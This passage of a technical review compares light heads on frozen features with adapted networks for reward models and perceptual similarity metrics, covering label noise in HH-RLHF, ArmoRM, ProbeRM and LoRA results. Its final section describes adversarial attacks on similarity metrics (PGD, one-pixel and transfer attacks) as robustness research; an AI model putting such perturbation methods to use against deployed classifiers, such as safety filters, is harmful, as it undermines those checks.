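New annotators agreed with the labels even less. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) showed 50 people pairs of replies from a selection of 300 fairly short pairs, and their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time. On some trials, Wu showed people the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They noticed the swap only 9% of the time. Many of the choices may have been close calls, or people may not have read the replies carefully.

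In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) adapted the language model Qwen3.5-9B by training it on about 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs with LoRA and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the chosen replies more probable relative to the rejected ones. A reply's score is how much training has raised its log probability. The adapted model matched 68.5% of the test labels, which is better than the people did.

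| Method or people | Agreement with HH-RLHF labels |
|---|---|
| Picking the longer reply | 51.8% |
| New annotators (Wu) | 56.1% |
| Linear probe (Kirin) | 61.5% |
| Anthropic researchers | about 63% |
| Language models asked which reply is better (Song and colleagues) | about 63% |
| Small nonlinear head (Kirin) | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B adapted with DPO (Song and colleagues) | 68.5% |

The rows use different samples of pairs, so small differences mean little. A trained model has an advantage over a new annotator because it can learn the habits of the people who made the labels. The adapted model scored about 68%, so the noise ceiling must be at least that high. The linear probe's lead over guessing (50%) is 62% of the adapted model's lead, and the nonlinear head's is 81%. Part of the remaining gap may come from the backbone, since Qwen3.5-9B is more than three times the size of Ouro and learned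 from five times as many pairs.

Mislabelled test pairs also lower every score. Song and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check test pairs against similar pairs, and it marked 18.4% of a random sample as mislabelled. At that rate, a perfect judge would score about 82%. But when two other language models checked the pairs the method had flagged, any two of the three agreed only 60 to 68% of the time, so the estimate is rough. Correcting the errors the method found in the training data raised the adapted model's accuracy by only half a point.

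Random label errors harm pairwise accuracy much less than they shrink the differences between scores. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A, and someone then flips 30% of the labels at random. The share of labels for A falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, which is still a majority, so a model can learn the right order from enough data. But the difference in Bradley-Terry scores falls from 0.85 to 0.32. Wu found the same pattern in practice. A fully trained network with 86 million parameters stayed above 61% accuracy with 30% of its training labels flipped, but the average gap between its scores had halved by the time 16% were flipped. An accuracy of 61.5% is therefore weak evidence that the score differences are the right size.

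### ArmoRM and ProbeRM

Kirin's head learned from noisy choices and used a backbone with no reward-model training. Engineers who want a useful scorer usually start with a backbone already trained on preferences and give the head more detailed labels.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, which uses linear regression on the frozen features of a reward model based on Llama-3 8B. The regression is trained on data from eight datasets and predicts 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Most of the predicted ratings rise with verbosity, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each one, chosen to bring the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. A small network takes the prompt and outputs a weight for each rating, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request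 and hardly at all for a maths problem.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its backbone. It scored over ten points higher on difficult chat comparisons and on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on easier chat. The heads also learned from more data, including ten preference datasets for the weighting network, so the design may not explain the whole improvement.

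Wang and colleagues built ProbeRM similarly, using two sizes of the language model Qwen3 as backbones. They first trained each backbone as an ordinary reward model, using LoRA and the Bradley-Terry loss on 95,017 preference pairs. Then they froze the backbone, including the LoRA matrices.

For each response, ProbeRM takes features from six layers spread through the network. From each layer it takes the features at the token that ends the response, and the average over all the tokens of the answer. Joining these twelve lists gives 30,720 numbers for the 4B model (four billion parameters) and 49,152 for the 8B model. ProbeRM rescales each number to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data. Five linear heads turn the resulting list z into scores for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context:

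score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + b)))

This formula keeps each score between 1 and 5. The reward is the unweighted average of the five scores, so anyone can see which quality raised or lowered it. For the 4B model, the five heads have 153,605 trainable parameters in total.

Two language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, each scored the responses from 1 to 5 on each quality. The scoring guide has 25 criteria, which GPT-6.1-Sol derived from 70 human-labelled preference pairs. The heads were trained on 18,800 responses to predict the average of the two models' scores. These targets include no human ratings, although preference labels had already shaped the features.

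The table compares ProbeRM with Skywork-8B, an ordinary reward model, and with GLM5.3-flash, a language model that judges by writing out an answer.

| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Teachers' choices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeRM 4B | 68.2 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 61.5 | 66.0 |
| ProbeRM 8B | 69.5 | 65.3 | 73.0 | 64.4 | 68.1 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 65.4 | 53.4 | 67.6 | 53.6 | 60.0 |
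| Skywork-8B | 71.5 | 60.8 | 70.0 | 56.5 | 64.7 |
| GLM5.3-flash | 68.8 | 61.6 | 79.9 | 60.1 | 67.6 |

The first three benchmarks mostly test whether a scorer ranks a correct response above an incorrect one. In most of RewardBench 2, the correct response must outscore three incorrect ones, so guessing would score 25%. The fourth test bears most directly on human preference. It has 1,000 pairs of replies from real educational software, and teachers chose the better reply in each pair without knowing which model had written it. With that many pairs, the 95% interval around 64.4% is about three points either way.

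Some of the rival scores on the fourth test are too low to be fair comparisons. Ties, refusals and unreadable answers count as errors, which is probably why Qwen3-4B scored only 16.1% as a written judge, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

ProbeRM is fast because it generates no text. The 4B version scored all four benchmarks in 1,351 seconds and the 8B version in 1,997. AutoRubric, which prompts Qwen3 models of the same sizes with written criteria, took 17.5 and 20.7 times as long. Ordinary reward models don't generate text either, and those in the comparison took 1,626 to 1,806 seconds, slightly less than ProbeRM 8B. The linear heads themselves therefore save no time over an ordinary reward model.

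Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. These are averages over the four benchmarks.

| Version | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model from the LoRA stage, without the five heads | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| Five heads on Qwen3 without the LoRA stage | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| One head trained on the average mark, with the LoRA stage | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| Full ProbeRM | 66.0 | 68.1 |

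Preference training of the backbone added only one or two points. The heads on ordinary Qwen3 already beat the LoRA reward model by about 3.5 points, so most of the improvement seems to come from the marks from the two larger models. But Qwen3 is a chat model, so its features may reflect earlier preference training by its developers. Splitting the mark into five qualities improved ranking slightly at 8B and hardly at all at 4B, so the main benefit of splitting is more detailed feedback.

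That feedback is only partly specific. Wang and colleagues had a language model make 200 good responses worse in one quality at a time, and people corrected the edits. For each quality, the matching head's score fell the most on average, but edits that reduced clarity lowered the compliance score by 0.86, almost as much as the 0.93 drop in the clarity score.

### What do reward models' features contain?

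Training on preferences could add information to a backbone's features, or it could mainly teach the last layer to use information they already contained. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze reward models and trained linear classifiers on their final-layer features. Each classifier predicts a label for one of six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. The easy version of the task has two labels for each quality, and the hard version has three.

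On the easy version, the highest-scoring reward model, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6%, while the Llama chat model it was built on averaged 75.2%. On the hard version they scored 67.0% and 62.0%. No reward model ranked high on all six qualities. Huo and colleagues conclude that preference training puts human preferences into the features, though not evenly. (One sentence in the paper describes the baselines as trained on preferences too, but the comparison treats them as models without that training.)

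The figures support less than that. Two unrelated reward models, with 13 billion and 2 billion parameters, have practically the same six accuracies on the easy version, though in a different order, which looks like a slip in the table. Most likely, both sets of classifiers gave every response the most common label. These accuracies average 74.4%, so the Llama baseline may be less than a point better than a classifier that ignores the features. Each classifier made only one pass through its 10,000 to 15,000 training examples, at a low learning rate, and longer training might have extracted more from the features.

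Harmlessness is a clear exception. Both suspicious models score 54.5% on it, the Llama chat model scores 80.4%, and GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scores 90.9%. Information about harm was evidently present before the reward training, which made it easier to extract. On helpfulness, the closest of the six qualities to general preference, the Llama chat model scores 66.3% and GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scores 71.1%. Always giving the most common label would probably score about 72%.

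Huo and colleagues also used the features to flag unreliable rewards. They clustered the features of labelled responses and measured how far each new response was from the nearest cluster. They then trained a chat model against a reward model, skipping responses that were far from every cluster. The trained model won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 57.3% after ordinary training and 54.3% when the same number of responses were skipped at random.

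### Training on planted errors

Li and colleagues use no preference labels for training. Their backbones are Qwen3-VL chat models, which accept images as well as text. They start with captions that people wrote for photographs and automatically make a worse copy of each, usually by changing a colour, number, size or position, so that a red fence becomes blue. Other copies have shuffled sentences or end with part of another image's caption. A linear head on the frozen features learns to score the real caption above the altered one. Building 22,000 such pairs takes ten seconds on a single processor core.

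The altered copies have to resemble the originals closely. Li and colleagues tried using human captions as the better examples and the model's own captions as the worse ones. The resulting head matched only 36% of the labels on a benchmark, well below chance. It had apparently learned to distinguish human writing from a model's, which didn't help when models had written both responses.

The method uses human labels only to choose the layer. For the 4B backbone, a head on features from six layers below the top scored 5.8 points higher than one on the last layer. For the 8B and 32B backbones, the best layer was twelve below the top. ProbeRM gained less than a point from using six layers instead of only the last, perhaps because its LoRA stage had trained the last layer to support a reward score.

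Li and colleagues used the benchmark from *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) to choose the layer, so the other two benchmarks in this table are better tests. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Test | 32B head | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, overall | 73.3 | 72.8 |
| – correctness of general answers | 72.6 | 62.6 |
| – preference between general answers | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| – knowledge | 64.3 | 72.0 |
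| VL-RewardBench | 72.4 | 65.8 |
| MMRB2, average of four tasks | 59.9 | 59.7 |

The head clearly beats GPT-4o only on VL-RewardBench, where 749 of the 1,247 pairs test for hallucinations, meaning statements that the image does not support. It gets 81.0% of those pairs and 66.3% of the reasoning pairs right, but only 47.5% of the general pairs, which is no better than guessing. If the three groups had equal weight, it would score 64.9%. The detailed results on Multimodal RewardBench show the same pattern, with the head doing better than GPT-4o on correctness and worse on preference. This is what one would expect from a head that learned to find wrong details in captions.

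On MMRB2, the 32B backbone scored 64.6% when it wrote its judgments, 4.7 points more than the head on its frozen features. The model must therefore be able to use information that the head does not extract. The head needs one pass through the model per response, while the judge has to write a verdict for each order of the two responses.

Experts do not always agree on the examples in these benchmarks either. For long, open-ended answers, *Multimodal RewardBench* collected judgments from three expert annotators per example. Even with improved instructions, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct only 75% of the time.

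### When the frozen features are not enough

Li and colleagues also trained heads on RLAIF-V, a curated set of preference pairs labeled by AI models. This table compares the two kinds of training data at 15,000 pairs each, on the 2B backbone. The last column leaves out the test pairs that overlap with RLAIF-V.

| Training pairs | Backbone | New pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench, no overlap |
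|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one changed word | Frozen | 82.0 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| RLAIF-V | Frozen | 55.1 | 57.7 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | Trained | 63.7 | 68.6 | 72.7 |

The frozen head barely learned the curated preferences, even on new pairs from the same dataset. Training the backbone raised accuracy on those pairs by nearly nine points and on Multimodal RewardBench by eleven. A changed colour or number seems easy to extract from the features at this layer, but whatever distinguishes two complete answers does not. The captions are also 2.4 times as long as the RLAIF-V responses, so the heads trained on captions had more text to learn from.

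Heads with similar total scores on a benchmark can differ widely by category. Li and colleagues sorted the altered captions by how much each change lowered CLIP's similarity between image and caption. They trained one head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on a quarter with almost no drop. The two heads scored 60.3% and 59.7% on the trainable categories of Multimodal RewardBench. The first head did better on hallucinations, with 78.4% against 72.0%, but worse on reasoning, with 56.8% against 63.4%. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and many changes in the second group had little effect on similarity because they came late in the text. The two heads may therefore differ partly in which parts of a caption they learned to check for errors.

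Length can distort a total score just as badly. On the safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench, the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7%. In a separate check of such heads, scores fell with length at 2B and rose at 8B, with correlations of −0.57 and 0.44. With the safety and bias category included, the smaller model leads by 70.8% to 65.9%. On the five categories that Li and colleagues consider informative, the larger model leads by 65.8% to 60.2%. Two thirds of the altered captions were the same length as the originals, but length still affected the score.

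### Choices, marks and planted errors

| Head | What it learned to predict | Preference training of the backbone | Accuracy on people's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin | Crowdworkers' choices | None as a reward model | 61.5–64.9% |
| ProbeRM | Marks from two language models | 95,017 pairs | 61.5–64.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Which caption is the original | None beyond the chat model's own | 61.0–63.8% |

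The last column uses the HH-RLHF choices for Kirin, the teachers' choices for ProbeRM and the preference category of Multimodal RewardBench for Li and colleagues. The questions and raters differ, so the close match is partly a coincidence, but none of the three heads predicted more than 65% of human preferences correctly. The much higher figures, such as 81% on hallucinations, come from tests where one response contains a definite error.

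Noise in the human choices could explain much of this. On HH-RLHF, the adapted 9B model reaches 68%, so noise isn't the whole explanation there. For the other two tests, nobody has published enough repeated judgments of the same pairs to say how much higher a perfect scorer could go.

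## Light heads compared with adapted networks: labels needed and transfer to new data

In principle, an adapted network can do anything a light head can, because training could leave the backbone unchanged and adjust only the last layer. When it does worse, the labels may be too few or too noisy to set so many weights, the training settings may be wrong, or the test data may differ from the training data. Telling these causes apart requires experiments that use the same backbone and labels and vary only which weights are trained.

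### Few labels, or many wrong ones

Sun and colleagues varied the number and quality of labels. They took 40,000 prompts from each of the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF and had three language models write ten replies to every prompt. A stronger reward model then scored the replies, and these scores, rather than human choices, determined which reply in a pair was labeled better.

The researchers then added errors, mostly to pairs with similar scores, since people also make more mistakes when the options are close. They set the overall error rate at about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45%, where 50% would be guessing, and trained on 500 to 10,000 pairs.

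The researchers trained two light heads on frozen Gemma-2B features: a small nonlinear network and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. For comparison, they also trained GPT-2, an older language model, and adapted Gemma-2B itself with LoRA.

The heads beat GPT-2 in every condition, but the backbones differ, so this may only mean that Gemma-2B has better features. The comparison with Gemma-2B adapted with LoRA is more informative because the backbone is the same. With few pairs or very noisy labels, the heads did as well as LoRA or better. On the harmless task, they did about as well in all conditions. On the helpful task, LoRA gained more from additional and more accurate labels, and overtook the heads. The heads' results also varied less between training runs.

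The difference between the tasks is consistent with Huo and colleagues' finding that linear classifiers could easily extract harmlessness, but not helpfulness, from the features of an ordinary chat model. If the features already separate harmful replies from harmless ones, adapting the backbone adds little.

Label errors increase the number of labels needed. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the wrong labels cancel some of the right ones, and the average signal per label is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The noise in each label stays about the same, so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)². By this rough calculation, 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 100 correct ones at 45% error, 400 at 40%, 1,600 at 30% and 8,100 at 5%. The calculation assumes that errors fall evenly on all pairs, which was not so here, but it explains why noisy labels favour a small head,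 just as having few labels does.

Human choices are probably closest to the 30% condition, since roughly a quarter of the individual choices in HH-RLHF may differ from the majority's. The heads might therefore perform well on real choices, but the experiment can't confirm this because a reward model's scores may be easier or harder to imitate than people's judgments.

The heads also need far less computing time. LightGBM took 8 seconds, the small network 28 seconds, GPT-2 15 minutes, and Gemma-2B with LoRA 79 minutes. The heads' times exclude computing the features. The features are available without a separate pass only when the backbone wrote the reply, although Sun and colleagues describe them as a free by-product of writing it. Here Gemma-2B also processed the replies of two other models, which required a separate pass.

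Saved features help most when researchers repeat an evaluation. Testing a language-model scorer on 500 replies to each of 2,000 prompts, for both tasks and all three reply-writing models, takes six million passes and over 100 hours on a graphics card. A head using saved features can score the replies for one task and one model in about a minute. Sun and colleagues trained and tested 12,000 heads in under a day on one 128-core machine. They concede that this advantage may not last if computing keeps getting cheaper.

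### The same number of weights in different places

A light head usually has far fewer weights than an adapted network. But in *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences*, Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2026) gave one head 2.36 million weights, almost exactly as many as the LoRA matrices they added to CLIP's image encoder. The head was a small nonlinear network on frozen CLIP features.

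Qwen3.5-397B, a large model that accepts images and text, provided the labels by rating how alike pairs of dog photographs were by one of five criteria, such as breed or background. For each criterion, the researchers trained a linear head, a small network and a LoRA version on the same 1,000 photographs to make similarities between the features match the ratings. They then compared similarities and ratings on 31,125 pairs of new photographs of the same breeds. The table gives the rank correlations, which they call fidelity.

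| Criterion | Untrained CLIP | Linear head | Small network | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breed | 0.28 | 0.622 | 0.734 | 0.794 |
| Colour and lighting | 0.34 | 0.491 | 0.673 | 0.747 |
| Pose and viewpoint | 0.49 | 0.564 | 0.674 | 0.748 |
| Coat texture | 0.19 | 0.699 | 0.826 | 0.874 |
| Background | 0.27 | 0.730 | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.621 | 0.759 | 0.816 |

On average, the linear head achieves 61% of LoRA's improvement over untrained CLIP and the small network achieves 89%. The frozen features must therefore contain most of what the judge responds to, though a linear map cannot extract some of it.

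LoRA's lead is much larger on new breeds. The researchers used each photograph as a query, ranked the others by similarity, and measured how close to the top the photographs of the same breed were. The measure, mean average precision, is 100 for a perfect ranking. This table covers the models trained on the breed criterion. The LoRA weight counts for ranks 8 and 128 are scaled from the count for rank 32, because the number of weights is proportional to the rank (the inner dimension of the added matrices).

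| Version | Weights trained in or on the image encoder | Fidelity | Precision on unseen breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained CLIP | 0 | 0.281 | 22.1 |
| Linear head | 0.26 million | 0.622 | 36.0 |
| Small network | 2.36 million | 0.734 | 44.9 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.59 million | 0.784 | 60.7 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 2.36 million | 0.794 | 60.2 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 9.44 million | 0.792 | 53.9 |

LoRA at rank 8 has a quarter as many weights as the small network but still beats it, so changing the earlier layers must help in a way that extra capacity at the end does not. Raising the rank to 128 hardly changes fidelity but lowers precision on unseen breeds by six points. Too high a rank can evidently hurt transfer even when scores on familiar breeds remain good.

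The gains also extend beyond dogs, with precision averaged over textures, flowers, cars and pets rising by 5.5 points with the linear head, 8.2 with the small network and 14.7 with LoRA. This is the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues' feature-distortion argument suggests, but that argument assumes nearly ideal pretrained features, and CLIP's features are not ideal for telling breeds apart.

The training settings probably make the heads look worse than they are. Ghiasvand and colleagues chose settings that worked well for LoRA and used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for the heads. Their optimizer changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. After 3,000 steps, no entry of the linear map can have changed by much more than 0.03, although its diagonal entries started at 1. Small changes to many entries can add up, but a better-tuned linear head might well have come closer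 to LoRA.

All the versions also used a penalty to keep CLIP's matching of images with text close to the original. Without this penalty, LoRA had the same fidelity, but CLIP's average accuracy at naming the content of images on 12 benchmarks fell from 62.3% to 56.7%. Adapting a backbone can therefore damage its other abilities without affecting its similarity scores.

The researchers tested LoRA, but not the heads, with fewer labels. Cutting the rated pairs to a third, about 15,000, lowered LoRA's fidelity on breeds from 0.794 to 0.781. It remains unclear whether a head would outperform LoRA with a few hundred ratings.

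### Human judgments of patches and whole images

People supplied the labels for LPIPS and DreamSim. Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of LPIPS for each of AlexNet, SqueezeNet and VGG, all on the same 300,000 judgments of damaged image patches. For the first version, they trained only the channel weights on a frozen network. For the second, they tuned the whole pretrained network, and for the third, they trained the whole network from random weights.

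| Version | Kinds of damage seen in training | Output of real programs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, equal weights | 76.8 | 63.9 |
| Frozen, learned channel weights | 79.3 | 64.8 |
| Whole network tuned | 80.7 | 64.3 |
| Whole network trained from scratch | 80.0 | 64.7 |

Compared with training only the head, tuning the whole network adds 1.4 points on familiar damage and loses about half a point on the real programs. For AlexNet the loss is a full point, and the tuned network does worse than the frozen one with equal weights. These differences are small, so training only the head's few weights clearly sacrifices very little.

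With 300,000 judgments, the network trained from scratch does nearly as well as the others, so pretraining is hardly needed for this task. Zhang and colleagues thought they had nearly enough data because their best tuned network scored 81.4%, close to the 82.6% that one person scores when predicting another's choices. But always picking the majority choice would score 87.2%, so there was more room to improve than they thought.

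Adaptation has a clear advantage in DreamSim. Fu and colleagues compared frozen features, a small network with one hidden layer on top of them, and LoRA. The table gives the percentage of NIGHTS test triplets on which each version matches human judgments.

| Backbone | Frozen | Small network | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.1 | 87.3 | 93.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6 | 89.9 | 95.5 |
| DINO | 90.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 |
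| MAE | 82.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO combined | 90.8 | 93.4 | 96.2 |

The small network achieves between a quarter and two thirds of LoRA's improvement, depending on the backbone. In five training runs with the combined backbone, the small network scored between 92.9% and 93.9%, and LoRA scored between 95.1% and 96.3%, so the gap is too large to be chance.

LoRA changed only about 0.67% of each backbone's weights, which is probably about as many weights as the small network had. It also did better than tuning every weight. As with the dog photographs, the benefit seems to come from changing earlier layers a little.

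Adaptation may have won so clearly here partly because the labels contain almost no errors. LoRA also did best with such labels in Sun and colleagues' work. NIGHTS has 15,941 training triplets, each with about seven unanimous votes. To build the dataset, the researchers showed people triplets nearly 478,000 times, at a cost of $4,780, and kept a fifth of the original 100,000 triplets. This filtering raised the cost of each usable triplet to about 24 cents.

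BAPPS and NIGHTS also differ in what people judge. Local texture matters for the small patches in BAPPS, and it is easy to extract from early layers. Pose and layout matter for NIGHTS, but they may have little weight in the final features of a network trained to match images with captions or to ignore changes in them. A head can amplify the pose and layout information that remains, but recovering details that later layers have discarded requires adapting the network.

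### Carrying over to other judgments

The channel weights in LPIPS carried over to new kinds of image damage, but the task stayed the same. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether a head also helps when the task changes. They fitted a linear map to the odd-one-out choices in THINGS and applied it, without further training, to two datasets, one of 118 photographs and one of 144. In each dataset, 20 people had arranged the images on a screen so that similar ones were close together.

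For each dataset, the researchers correlated the similarities between a network's features with the similarities in people's arrangements. The head fitted to THINGS improved the match substantially on both datasets, so it had learned something about how people group objects in general, not only how they answer one type of question. But all three datasets show recognizable objects, so the test gives little evidence about other kinds of image. Networks that matched people well without the head also tended to match them well with it, with rank correlations of 0.75 for one dataset and 0.52 for the other.

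Tuning on judgments of appearance transfers less well to judgments about kinds of object. After tuning on NIGHTS, the networks of Fu and colleagues mostly agreed better with people on BAPPS but worse on THINGS. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* reports that LoRA tuning on NIGHTS raised the BAPPS scores of three CLIP models from 68–69% to 71–72%, slightly above the 69.8% of LPIPS, which was trained on BAPPS. The loss on THINGS is understandable, since the images in a NIGHTS triplet show the same kind of thing and the labels therefore train the network to focus on other differences.

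The same paper tests whether tuned networks can find unsafe images. Each new image gets the label of the most similar of 1,500 labelled images. The labels are safe, pornographic and an intermediate category. The table shows the percentage of images labelled correctly before and after LoRA tuning on NIGHTS. The last three backbones had already been trained to resist small perturbations before this tuning.

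| Backbone | NIGHTS | Safe images | Pornographic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2 → 94.5 | 79.0 → 72.2 | 86.8 → 92.8 |
| DINO, robust | 90.9 → 95.0 | 80.2 → 69.0 | 84.4 → 80.4 |
| CLIP, robust, trained to keep its original features | 90.6 → 95.3 | 88.6 → 78.4 | 92.2 → 85.0 |
| CLIP, robust, trained on ImageNet labels | 92.3 → 95.0 | 74.2 → 80.2 | 79.0 → 80.0 |

A better score on the human judgments in NIGHTS did not predict better retrieval. All four backbones improved on NIGHTS, but two got worse at finding both safe and unsafe images, by 4 to 11 points. Ordinary DINO shifted towards classifying images as unsafe, which left its average almost unchanged. The remaining CLIP model improved, perhaps because its earlier training on ImageNet labels had already reduced its accuracy on this task.

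The same tuning also helps with other tasks. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, tuned several backbones on NIGHTS with LoRA, froze them again and used their features for tasks such as counting objects. To estimate the count in a new image, they looked up the most similar images with known counts. The tuned features did better in 35 of 36 comparisons. The images in many NIGHTS triplets differ in the number of objects, so tuning on the human choices may have led the networks to represent number.

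The tuned features also did better in 16 of 20 comparisons on dividing an image into labelled regions and in 27 of 36 on estimating depth. Across both tasks, tuning improved the older DINO in 27 of 28 comparisons but DINOv2 in only 16 of 28. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 had less to gain on some of the datasets because its developers had used them to select its pretraining images.

In another test, the researchers used each backbone to find three labelled examples similar to a new image, then gave those examples to a separate model that accepts images and text. That model answered more accurately with examples found by the tuned backbones, even on medical images. But the tuned features were worse for classifying ordinary photographs, which the original backbones already did well. Tuning on human judgments from NIGHTS gave larger overall gains than tuning on those from BAPPS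 or THINGS.

With a light head, these trade-offs are optional. The original features remain available for classification or retrieval, and the head can be applied only where a prediction of human judgment is needed. An adapted network can offer the same choice if the original is kept too, but then every image has to pass through two networks.

### Heads for one person

All these models predict the choices of a group. A model of one person has to learn from far fewer labels, so a light head is an obvious choice. But even with about 224 ratings per person, the heads that Conwell and colleagues fitted to individuals probably did no better than their head for the whole group.

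The difficulty is the number of weights. Suppose that a person's taste is a weighted sum of k features, that these vary independently and by similar amounts between items, and that a perfect model of this taste would predict 75% of the person's choices. Fitting the weights to n choices leaves an error in each of the k − 1 directions at right angles to the true weights, and the variance of each error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The standard large-sample approximation for logistic regression then gives

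accuracy ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) × arcsin(0.71 / √(1 + 2(k − 1)/n))

This holds roughly when n is several times k. With 10 features, 50 choices give an accuracy of about 71%, and 100 give 73%. With 2,048 features, it takes about 23,000 choices to reach 73%. At the pace of the NIGHTS workers, about 20 choices a minute, 100 choices take five minutes and 23,000 take 19 hours. Each choice would take much longer if workers had to read two chatbot replies instead of looking at three pictures.

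A practical head for one person therefore needs a short list of features that already matter to people's preferences. Barreto and colleagues (2025) proposed this for language models in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Their method learns a shared set of reward features from many raters, then fits only their weights for each new person. The shared part can be a fully adapted network because it is trained on the whole group's choices.

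ArmoRM's 19 ratings could serve as such a list. If the person's taste depended only on those ratings, 100 choices would be enough, by the formula, to weight them with about 71% accuracy. A penalty that pulls the weights towards the group's average would further reduce the number of choices needed for people with typical tastes. But if someone cares about a quality that the shared features leave out, more choices will not help, and the features have to change.

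### When a head is enough

In these comparisons, the evidence for a light head is strongest where the frozen features already represent what people respond to. The table also includes two comparisons from *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, which used photographs and CLIP backbones.

| Judgment | Source of labels | Familiar kinds of data | New kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness of replies | Reward model | About equal | Not tested |
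| Helpfulness of replies | Reward model | LoRA better with many accurate labels | Not tested |
| Similarity of dogs | Vision-language model | LoRA better | LoRA better |
| Damaged patches (BAPPS) | People | Tuned network slightly better | Head slightly better |
| Similar whole images (NIGHTS) | People | LoRA clearly better | No matched figures |
| Contest photographs (AVA) | People | About equal | Not tested |
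| Technical quality (KonIQ-10k) | People | Tuned network clearly better | Not tested |

For contest scores or damaged patches, a light head is at most a point or two less accurate than an adapted network. It is also the safer choice when there are only a few hundred labels or when nearly half of the labels are wrong. Adaptation is worthwhile when there are thousands of accurate labels and the judgment depends on details that the final features represent poorly, such as pose or blur. Li and colleagues' results on curated preference pairs labelled by AI models fit this pattern.

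The advice about small numbers of labels has the weakest support, because it comes from labels that a reward model supplied. The BAPPS and NIGHTS experiments used human judgments but compared heads with adapted networks at only one training-set size each. Finding out how many human choices adapted networks need to outperform light heads would require repeating Sun and colleagues' experiment with human choices, and with several raters per test pair to establish the noise ceiling.

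## Attacks with small perturbations

An attack on a similarity metric starts from a triplet that the metric gets right. Suppose people and the metric agree that copy A is closer to the reference than copy B. The attacker looks for a change to one of the images, too small for people to notice, that makes the metric choose B. People would still choose A, so the triplet now counts against the metric's robust accuracy.

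### What an attacker can change and know

Researchers limit the size of the change in one of two ways. Some limit the change to each pixel value, often to 4/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is four brightness steps. Others limit the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. In a 224 × 224 colour image, a length of 3 lets the attacker change every value by about two brightness steps, or make larger changes in a few places.

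An attacker with full access to the metric can compute its gradient. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that most helps the wrong copy. It pulls back any value that has passed the limit, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

An attack is harder without a copy of the metric. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *SEGA* that attackers who can only submit images and read the scores need nearly 10,000 queries per image. An attacker who cannot query the metric can compute the perturbation on a different model and hope it also works on the metric, but perturbations for image-quality models have mostly transferred poorly. *SEGA* tries to improve transfer by averaging the gradients of several models, each smoothed with random noise, to find changes that affect many models.

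Keeping a light head secret is probably weak protection, because its backbone is often public. One test in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* involved searching a collection for other photographs of the same Paris landmark. The attacker knew the backbone but not the collection, and altered the query photograph to move its CLIP features as far as possible from their original values. With changes of up to 4/255, mean average precision fell from 74.6 to 2.4.

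### The first systematic tests

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used the 12,227 BAPPS test triplets on which all five judges had agreed. They perturbed the copy that people had found closer to the reference until the metric changed its choice or the attack reached its limit. For PGD, the limit was about four brightness steps per pixel value. They also tried an attack that changes a single pixel of the 64 × 64 patch and needs only the metric's output. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments that each attack reversed. The DISTS metric compares overall statistics of a network's features instead of comparing the features position by position.

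| Metric | PGD on all pixels | One pixel changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference (L2) | 24 | 43 |
| SSIM | 54 | 18 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78 | 82 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88 | 66 |
| DISTS | 21 | 67 |

Even a metric that just subtracts pixels can be attacked. If the two copies are almost equally far from the reference, a small change can swap their order under any metric. A reversal alone is therefore weak evidence that a metric has learned something strange, but PGD reversed far more judgments by LPIPS than by pixel difference.

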